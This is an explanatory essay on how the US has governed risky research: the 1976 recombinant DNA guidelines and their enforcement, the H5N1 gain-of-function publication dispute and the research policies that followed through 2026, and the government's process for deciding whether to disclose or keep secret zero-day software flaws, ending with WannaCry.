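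A researcher studying bird genes in *E. coli* might cut up all of a bird's DNA and insert the mixture into the bacteria, which was called a "shotgun" experiment. This required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment, because nobody could say which genes or hidden viruses the mixture contained. If she first purified one fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, she could lower either type of containment by one level. Once she had thoroughly characterised a bacterial clone from the mixture and had enough evidence that it was harmless, she could work with it at P2 and EK1.

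| DNA inserted into *E. coli* | Containment required |
|---|---|
| All of a bird's DNA, in fragments | P3 with EK2 |
| One purified bird fragment with no harmful genes | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| A characterised, harmless clone of bird DNA | P2 with EK1 |
| All of a primate's DNA, from adult tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

The same shotgun experiment with DNA from an adult monkey needed much stronger containment, because a monkey's viruses and genes were more likely to affect people. The guidelines allowed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. But in January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the researcher would have needed access to a P4 laboratory.

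Most of these categories depended on facts a reviewer could read in a proposal, such as the species and the purity of the DNA. This resembles Schelling's advice to attach a threat to something visible. Deciding whether a gene was harmless took more judgement.

The guidelines also prohibited some experiments at any level of containment. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous classes of disease-causing organism or clone genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum. They also could not release a recombinant organism into the environment, or give microbes a drug resistance that they did not acquire naturally and that might undermine a treatment. If the DNA was known to make a harmful product, researchers could not grow cultures of more than 10 litres unless the advisory committee granted an exception.

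The scientist in charge of an experiment first assessed its hazard and included the assessment in the grant application. A biohazard committee at the university certified that the laboratory met the standard, and the scientists who reviewed applications for NIH checked the assessment. These reviewers could refer disagreements to the advisory committee or to a new NIH office. Only the NIH director could certify an EK2 or EK3 system. According to Fredrickson, American scientists had wanted this arrangement because they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments. It caused delays because NIH had to approve every change to a project in advance.

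### Grants as the penalty

The guidelines were not law. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that an agency could enforce them on researchers who received federal money. Losing that money was a serious threat to a university scientist who depended on grants, and NIH could withdraw it without going to court. Detection was weaker, and the public learned of the first known breach from a journalist.

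In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone. They used a plasmid that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently did not understand the difference when he started. By Cook-Deegan's account he learned on 4 February that the plasmid lacked certification, but he did not destroy his insulin clones until 19 March. The case became public in September, when a reporter for *Science* wrote about it. NIH took no further action. The plasmid was safer than the certified one that Ullrich used when he repeated the work, so the breach had put nobody at extra risk.

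Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, and his recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months before investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), committed the one breach known to be deliberate. In 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to treat patients with sickle cell disease by inserting genes into their blood-forming cells. After a year the committee had not answered. In July 1980 he treated two patients with thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The Israeli review committee had asked UCLA and NIH whether the work came under the recombinant DNA guidelines, and nothing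 in the proposal suggested that it did. Cline used recombinant DNA without telling the Israelis beforehand. While he was abroad, or soon after, the UCLA committee turned him down because it wanted more experiments in mice first.

NIH asked UCLA for a report, appointed a committee to study it, and in January 1982 withheld $162,283 in continued funding from one of Cline's grants. It also required advance approval for his future work with recombinant DNA or human subjects, and sent the committee's findings to everyone who would judge his grant applications. Cline appealed, but the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), which does not name him. The board did not accept the slowness of UCLA's committee as an excuse, or the argument that no harm had resulted.

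Cline lost a grant for research in mice, even though its application had proposed neither human treatment nor recombinant DNA. He also resigned as chair of his department. But his appeal did not end until two years after he had treated the patients, when the penalty could no longer protect them and could only encourage compliance with later rules. Cook-Deegan considered the breach of the rules on human subjects much more serious than the breach of the DNA guidelines.

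### Companies outside the rules

NIH could not enforce its guidelines against a company with no federal grants, because it had no funding to withhold. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new statute could extend the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. By Fredrickson's count, members of Congress introduced 12 such bills in two years, some with heavy penalties. Scientists' organisations lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

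Companies complied voluntarily. They had some reason to, since lax practice at one firm could have revived the bills or prompted more cities to act. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already imposed a moratorium and lifted it in early 1977. Firms making medicines would also need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval to sell them. But voluntary compliance was hard to verify, and companies had a reason to submit less data because NIH had only a limited ability to protect the trade secrets in it. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency to use their existing powers to fill the gap.

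### Loosening the rules

The 1976 guidelines called for review at least once a year, but NIH had set no procedure for revising them. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months, but they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

The scientific case for relaxing the guidelines came quickly. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to share what they knew about *E. coli* K-12, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic organism by accident. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection much earlier. NIH also planned a study, led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, to test whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus could infect mice. Opponents sued to stop it and lost in March 1978. The study found the bacteria to be far less infectious than the virus itself.

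The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, after two rounds of public hearings. They exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. They also gave universities more responsibility and, this time, included a procedure for further changes, up to abolishing the rules. NIH amended them four more times by the end of 1980. Berg and Singer wrote that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and students in good high schools did some of them.

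The 1979 revision also changed the advisory committee. In July 1976, 13 of its 14 members had been scientists or physicians, and the other was a professor of public affairs. Califano added more members of the public, and the power to appoint members passed from the NIH director to Califano's office. The less specialised committee became useful sooner than planned, because Cline's experiments had raised questions about gene therapy that were only partly scientific. The committee began reviewing proposed trials one at a time, using a document with more than a hundred questions, and had considered 149 proposals by December 1996.

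By then the FDA was reviewing the same trials. In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee, but after meeting opposition it cut the membership from 25 to 15 instead. In 2019 NIH ended the case-by-case review, leaving individual trials to the FDA and local committees. It also renamed the advisory committee and broadened its role to cover emerging biotechnology.

NIH has proposed replacing the guidelines. According to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, it released a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The training company CITI Program says the new policy aims to cover biological hazards beyond recombinant DNA and reduce paperwork for some low-risk research. The old guidelines apply to a technique, so a natural microbe can fall outside them even if it is more dangerous than an engineered one. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists compulsory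 templates for accident reports and committee minutes, which would make local decisions easier to check.

The old argument about who should approve a change has also returned. Slides from NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) set out options for requests to lower containment from the second level to the first, in which either NIH or the local committee could make the final decision.

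### Did the scientists decide too much, about too little?

On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Most of those who voted the next day wanted to do the experiments, and NIH, which enforced the resulting rules, was also the main funder of the research.

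Berg replied that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves, though this set back their own work somewhat, and had let journalists watch them argue. He thought this won the public's trust. Fredrickson, who had to deal with what followed, remembered five years of recriminations, with lawsuits and angry town meetings. His hearings and the new public members partly addressed the complaint, but they came after the scientists had decided that the research would go ahead.

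Leaving out other experts also hurt the scientists. Infection specialists would probably have told them in 1975 what they learned at Falmouth in 1977, and many laboratories could have avoided years of unnecessary precautions.

A more awkward objection is that the feared hazard never appeared. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no risk in 1975 now looked right. If so, the rules may have prevented nothing. Fredrickson thought it unfair to hold this against people who could not have known it, and he would not count the technology's later benefits in their favour either. That is a good defence of the decision to be cautious, but the history of recombinant DNA contains no evidence that containment prevented an accident.

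The safety record is also weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments than about the rest. Most of those hundreds of millions of experiments were of kinds that NIH had come to regard as harmless, while work with toxins and serious pathogens stayed under tighter control, which later included separate rules for virus research.

Berg and Singer emphasised a different benefit of guidelines. NIH could relax them as knowledge grew, whereas a statute might have locked in rules based on the fears of 1977. This flexibility was far from automatic, since the rules were frozen in the years before 1979, but they did loosen, and much faster once they had an amendment procedure.

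Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well again. In 1975 the participants disagreed about a risk that experiments could measure, and nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. Experiments could not settle later disputes over embryos or genetically modified crops, which involved money and religious belief. In February 2025, scientists and others returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with biological weapons and artificial intelligence on the agenda. They produced separate appeals on different technologies, but no common rule like that of 1975.

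## Bird flu experiments: attempts to restrict publication and funding

The separate American rules for virus research grew out of a dispute over two papers on bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo each altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both studies.

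H5N1 was devastating bird populations at the time. It had infected few people and did not spread readily between them, but more than half of the known patients had died. Health officials worried that it might evolve to spread like ordinary flu, and the experiments suggested that it could. Fouchier and Kawaoka thought this was a reason to publish, but biosecurity advisers feared that someone could use the papers as instructions for making a pandemic virus.

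Biosecurity specialists call such work dual-use research because its results can be used for good or harm. The experiments also carried a risk of accidents. Withholding the methods from publication, as physicists had done with fission research in wartime, might hinder a terrorist, but it could not stop an altered virus from escaping a laboratory that already had it.

### The advisory board's reversal

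Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, had no power to block either paper. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, which asked the board for advice. On 20 December 2011 the board publicly recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but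 leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous.

The editors agreed to consider this only if someone found a way to give the full results to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, according to the NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012).

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that they defended the safety and importance of their research while agreeing to stop. As with the Berg letter of 1974, the signatories were the people most likely to do the experiments. But Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up less by waiting, because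 they already had results, whereas Berg's colleagues had stopped before getting any. The signatories extended the pause and ended it themselves after a year. By then, three of the leading researchers had argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and that others were close.

A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012 favoured full publication. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter saying so. The US government then asked the board to look again at revised versions of the papers.

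The board met on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught the altered virus from one another had not died of it, and national security officials gave a classified briefing. The board then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop cooperating on pandemic flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful results. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefit,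 because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too poor to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, complained in a letter that the meeting had been "one-sided". According to CTV News, he objected that the board heard how valuable the results would be for surveillance but received no briefing on how well surveillance worked. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had paid for the studies, arguing for publication at the meeting.

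### Why redaction failed

New data probably changed some votes, but the board had also lost its preferred option of sharing the details only with people who needed them, and had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In 1940 Breit's committee could pass a withheld paper to a small group of physicists, most of them in one country, but the people who might need the H5N1 details worked in health ministries and laboratories around the world. When board members asked in March how the government would share the details securely, officials said they had not yet found a way. Ken Berns, a board member, said afterwards that no agency had been willing to take on the job.

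American and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information also made limited sharing harder, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, and it granted one in April. Only the Dutch used a legal power to stop the paper in this dispute, and they did so only briefly. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

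By then, editors, officials and board members had copies of the drafts, and flu researchers had heard the main result in Malta. Ehrlich recalled leaks, some of them inaccurate, which board members could not correct because they had sworn to keep the discussions confidential. The board had wanted to publish the conclusion and hide the method, but it acknowledged that both teams had used well-known techniques. Even the redacted papers would have shown skilled laboratories that the experiment could succeed, which was the most useful hint and a good reason to try it.

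Ehrlich thought the main failure had come much earlier. A 2004 National Research Council report had marked this kind of research for special scrutiny, so the funder could have raised the problem when the scientists applied for money. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the virus already exists and the scientists' careers depend on publication.

### From papers to grants

The US government had already begun to shift its controls from journal publication to research grants. It released a policy on dual-use research during the March 2012 meeting and revised its approach repeatedly over the next 14 years. The disputed research came to be commonly called "gain-of-function", although biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless.

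| Date | Measure | What it covered | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Seven kinds of result with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The funding agency |
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | H5N1 made transmissible through the air among mammals | HHS |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible | Automatic, unless an agency head granted a waiver |
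| December 2017 | HHS review | Any pathogen enhanced until it was likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | HHS |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Similar, but including moderate disease | The funding department |
| July 2026 | Ban and new review | Seven kinds of result with any biological agent, if serious harm could follow | Banned outright; a single review body advises on borderline work |

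The 2013 framework set seven conditions for funding. Epstein considers one of them, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, the most important. It requires that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, studying it does little to prepare anyone for a pandemic, and it could cause one mainly by escaping from the laboratory that made it. HHS reviewed proposals at the department level, above the agency that wanted to fund them.

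In the summer of 2014 government laboratories made a series of mistakes. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, forgotten smallpox vials turned up in an NIH storeroom, and the CDC shipped a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered pandemic virus, but they happened in some of the country's leading laboratories.

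Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, helped organise the Cambridge Working Group, which urged scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that nobody could accurately assess its benefits in advance because the results were often unexpected.

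That October the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, but not a necessary project that could wait for the new rules.

The pause also stopped research that it may never have been meant to cover. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, had to halt all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he had not proposed to make a new virus. The early recombinant DNA rules usually set containment levels by the source and purity of the DNA, but the flu rules depended on predicting an experiment's result. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the result beforehand. Epstein answers that the alternative would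 be to finish an experiment before deciding whether to start it.

### Four projects in seven years

HHS ended the pause for its own grants in December 2017, when it introduced a permanent review. The review applied when researchers expected to enhance any pathogen to the point where it was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

Between 2017 and 2024 HHS reviewed four projects. It approved two in 2018 after changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein writes that the low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey of American biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless these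 possibilities explain the gap between the survey and HHS's four reviews, most of the relevant research was escaping review.

NIH could directly affect how many projects HHS reviewed, because HHS normally reviewed only those the funding agency referred to it. The best-known dispute concerned an NIH grant that supported work on altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

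At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to its reading, since the rule called for subjective judgement. But the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would examine it.

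In May 2024 the government suspended all active NIH grants to EcoHealth Alliance, the American non-profit that had passed the grant money to Wuhan, after members of Congress questioned its failure to meet reporting requirements. A House investigation had found no evidence that EcoHealth's research started the Covid-19 pandemic, and Epstein writes that five years on there was still no definitive evidence of where the virus came from.

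HHS did not name its reviewers. Anonymity may protect reviewers from harassment, but it prevented applicants and the public from checking the reviewers' expertise or conflicts of interest. One scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, told Undark about applying to NIH in February 2022 to study natural mutations in a weakened version of the Covid virus. An expert panel judged the project worth funding, but NIH referred it for special review over the team's objections. The scientists had no template for the documents they had to write and submitted them only in January 2024. They learned in July that the committee had turned them down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. This was probably the fourth project on Epstein's list, since the dates match.

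Ehrlich had proposed an independent presidential commission in 2014, with its own staff and budget and only a limited role for the agency that had funded the research. That summer the government dismissed the longest-serving members of the NSABB by unexpected email, which showed how easily it could replace its existing advisers. In 2024 a Senate committee approved Paul's Risky Research Review Act, with 14 of the committee's 15 members in support. The bill would have created an independent board with power to block federal funding. Three biosafety specialists objected that the board would be open to political pressure and could veto research that was not dangerous. The bill did not become law that year.

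### The 2024 policy and the ban that replaced it

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. It ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and extended review to pathogens likely to cause moderate disease, since Covid-19 had shown how much damage a less deadly virus could do. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in *The New York Times*, but he was disappointed that the public would get so little detail about risky projects. Epstein mainly objected that the policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so a researcher could now argue that basic knowledge gained from an unnatural virus might one day be valuable enough to justify the danger.

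The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The NIH announced, in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, that it would terminate support for such work by foreign institutions in countries of concern or places with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere.

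*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier rules it had absorbed. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow. These results include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening the protection that vaccines give, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, but it does not cover most purely computational work.

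Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets or might meet the definition. For borderline work, they and a committee at their institution prepare a risk assessment, which goes to a single national review body. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must supply their names and report publicly each year. This answers part of the complaint about secret reviewers, but the funding agencies set up the body and still make the final decision after receiving its advice.

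The penalties are heavier than before. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules, or fails to recognise and report dangerous results, can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a one-in-four chance of detecting cheating required a penalty more than four times the gain to deter it. Five years without federal money would probably exceed that for most university laboratories. An audit of paperwork may still miss an experiment that a scientist described misleadingly.

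Privately funded research remains the largest gap, as it was for recombinant DNA. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report their privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages those without federal funding to adopt similar controls. A ban that covered everyone would need an act of Congress.

The old rules are therefore gone, but the new review depends on further steps. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until it sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

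### The virologists' case and the answer to it

Virologists who oppose broad restrictions argue that research on dangerous viruses has practical uses and that nobody can tell in advance which experiments will matter. Kawaoka said that his work had already shown why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, argued that the laboratory work worrying policymakers was far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in nature. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objected similarly to the 2026 policy. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, called for investment in safe facilities and training instead of a ban, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

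They also point out that vague rules deter people from safe research. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of bird flu viruses weakened for laboratory use. University safety officers overestimated the danger and brought the police to confiscate the viruses, and the FBI telephoned her. She hired a lawyer, and by her account the university eventually accepted that the viruses were harmless. The university maintained that it had followed proper procedures. Lakdawala says she and others now avoid experiments that could be important for public health.

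Lipsitch disputes how useful the riskiest experiments are. He cites a mutation that crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory. As that strain continued to evolve in the wild, the same mutation became an advantage, and a drug-resistant virus carrying it spread around the world. Results from one strain may therefore mislead people about another. In a 2014 paper, he and a co-author argued that safer methods could answer many of the same questions, a claim Kawaoka denied.

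They also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a very large disaster. In an invented example, a laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of infecting a worker with an enhanced virus, and one such infection in 20 starts a pandemic. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then produce an average of 0.2 infections and roughly a 1 per cent risk of a pandemic. If that pandemic killed a million people, the programme's expected death toll would be 10,000. Some virologists argued that Lipsitch had misread the data on laboratory infections and exaggerated the risk. If the true infection rate were a tenth of the one assumed here, the expected death toll would still be 1,000, so the research would need a substantial benefit to justify it.

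Epstein accepts that basic science should not normally have to prove its benefits in advance, because a failed project wastes only money and effort. He thinks this argument fails when an accident could harm people all over the world, who have not agreed to the risk. His reply is strong for the few experiments that might create a pandemic virus. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the NSABB, estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work.

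The danger of the bird flu experiments is a much weaker reason to stop everything that a broad definition of risky research might cover. HHS reviewed four projects in seven years under the 2017 rules. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government paused 40 in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has spent more than a decade asking for tighter control, told reporters that agencies could apply the 2026 policy either too loosely or too strictly.

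## Software flaws: how the US government decides which to keep secret

With software flaws, the US government has to restrain its own spies, soldiers and police, whereas in the flu dispute it controlled what scientists did with federal money. An agency that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program can keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments or criminals, or it can tell the company that makes the program, which will normally repair the flaw for everyone. The repair also protects the agency's targets, so the agency gives up a tool it could have used each time it discloses a flaw.

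Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel describe the United States in *After the Flood* (2026) as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. They add that the government's main hackers, at the NSA, wanted to disclose some flaws because they thought them so dangerous.

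The NSA built its own procedure for weighing whether to disclose a flaw in the early 2000s, but according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, no procedure covered several agencies until 2010. That year the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process was secret until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about and exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic, for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal review biased towards disclosure.

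ODNI did not mention that agencies had ignored the review for its first three years. Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws during that period, and that it did so internally, without bringing them to the National Security Council as the rules required (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

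### How the board decides

The government released the original charter in 2016 because of a lawsuit, and published a revised one in November 2017. The revised charter gives ten agencies a seat on an Equities Review Board. Defense (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the Central Intelligence Agency, Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have obvious uses for secret flaws. Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State, Homeland Security and the White House budget office would be harmed more by insecure software, although Homeland Security also has investigators who might want to use a flaw. The National Security Council oversees the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat.

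A flaw goes through the process in these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits a description and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. They have five business days to state whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. If they disagree, they try to reach a consensus. If they cannot, the board votes.
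5. An agency that disputes the result can take the matter higher within the National Security Council system.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally has seven business days to tell the maker.

If the board withholds a flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a withheld flaw, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also choose an option between disclosing and withholding, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

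The charter lists four groups of considerations. For defence, the board asks how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations. It also considers how the government's relations with companies and with other countries would change if they learned that it had known about the flaw. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

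The considerations are sensible, but they have no fixed weights, and some of the answers are guesses. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft has trouble judging the risk from many flaws. The company may know its direct customers, but other firms build its code into medical devices and cash machines without telling it. She doubted that the government could do better.

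A flaw can bypass the board's review if an agency bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under an understanding that restricts its use. The agency still has to report such exclusions to the board's chair.

The first exception is hard to defend on safety grounds. As Zero Day explains, a seller that wants to offer the same flaw to other customers needs a non-disclosure agreement. The exception therefore removes from review some of the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have. It also gives an agency a reason to accept a secrecy clause it might otherwise refuse. The government would answer that sellers and allies would stop sharing flaws if it could not promise secrecy, which is probably true of some of them.

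### The figures so far

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency had kept the rest secret for national security reasons. A former White House official pointed out in a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News that the NSA had not said when it disclosed the flaws. He thought it reasonable to assume that it had used many of them to gather intelligence first. The 91 per cent includes any flaws that the agency exploited for years before reporting them.

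The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the first public annual count, in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had withheld the other 10 in earlier years. The law also requires ODNI to report how many of the disclosed flaws the makers have repaired, but ODNI said the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

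The count omits the flaws that the board kept secret. If 39 disclosures were 90 per cent of its decisions, it reviewed about 43 flaws and withheld about four. But ten of the disclosures were of flaws withheld in earlier years, and at four a year, ten flaws would take more than two years to accumulate. The board may have disclosed an unusual number of old flaws in 2023, or it may have been withholding more than the percentage suggests. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they do not know how many flaws skipped the review.

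ODNI was supposed to publish counts going back to 2018. When Senator Ron Wyden released the 2023 figures at the end of the Biden administration, they were the only ones available.

### The chance that someone else finds it

A secret flaw does the public no harm while only the government knows about it. The risk of keeping it secret therefore depends largely on how likely someone else is to find it, which specialists call the rediscovery or collision rate. In 2017, a RAND study put this rate at about 5.7 per cent a year, while a study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put it at 15 to 20 per cent.

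If the yearly chance *p* that someone finds the flaw stays constant, the chance that someone finds it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5.7 per cent a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 per cent.

| Yearly chance | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 68% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 79% |

The last column matters because RAND also found that the flaws in its sample generally lasted about seven years.

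Suppose that using a flaw for five years is worth 10 to the government, and that an enemy who found it in that time would do damage worth 25. Keeping the flaw secret makes sense only if the chance of an enemy finding it during those five years is below 40 per cent. If the chance is 5.7 per cent a year, the expected damage over the five years is about 6, and the board should keep the flaw secret. If it is 15 per cent a year, the expected damage is about 14, and the board should disclose the flaw. Board members who agree on the value of intelligence and the damage from an attack can still reach opposite decisions because they have read different studies.

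Reconsidering the decision each year does not remove the disagreement. If one year of use is worth 2, the break-even chance for that year is 8 per cent, which also lies between the two estimates.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. RAND examined about 200 flaws from a private stock collected for use in attacks, and checked how many had since become public. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports among thousands of flaws in products such as web browsers and phone software, many of which were probably easier to find. RAND's sample is likely to be closer to what an intelligence agency would keep. But both studies could count only discoveries that someone reported, so they would miss the finder the board should fear most, a foreign intelligence service that uses the same flaw secretly.

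### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computer files and demanding payment to release them. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments and sent some ambulances elsewhere. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

WannaCry spread using a tool that the NSA had built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools, began leaking them in 2016, and published this one in April 2017. By then the NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft, which had released a fix in March. Many organisations still had not installed it when WannaCry struck in May.

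The NSA was therefore only one of several parties to blame. But if it had disclosed the flaw years earlier, hospitals would have had more time to install the patch, and the stolen tool would have worked on far fewer machines.

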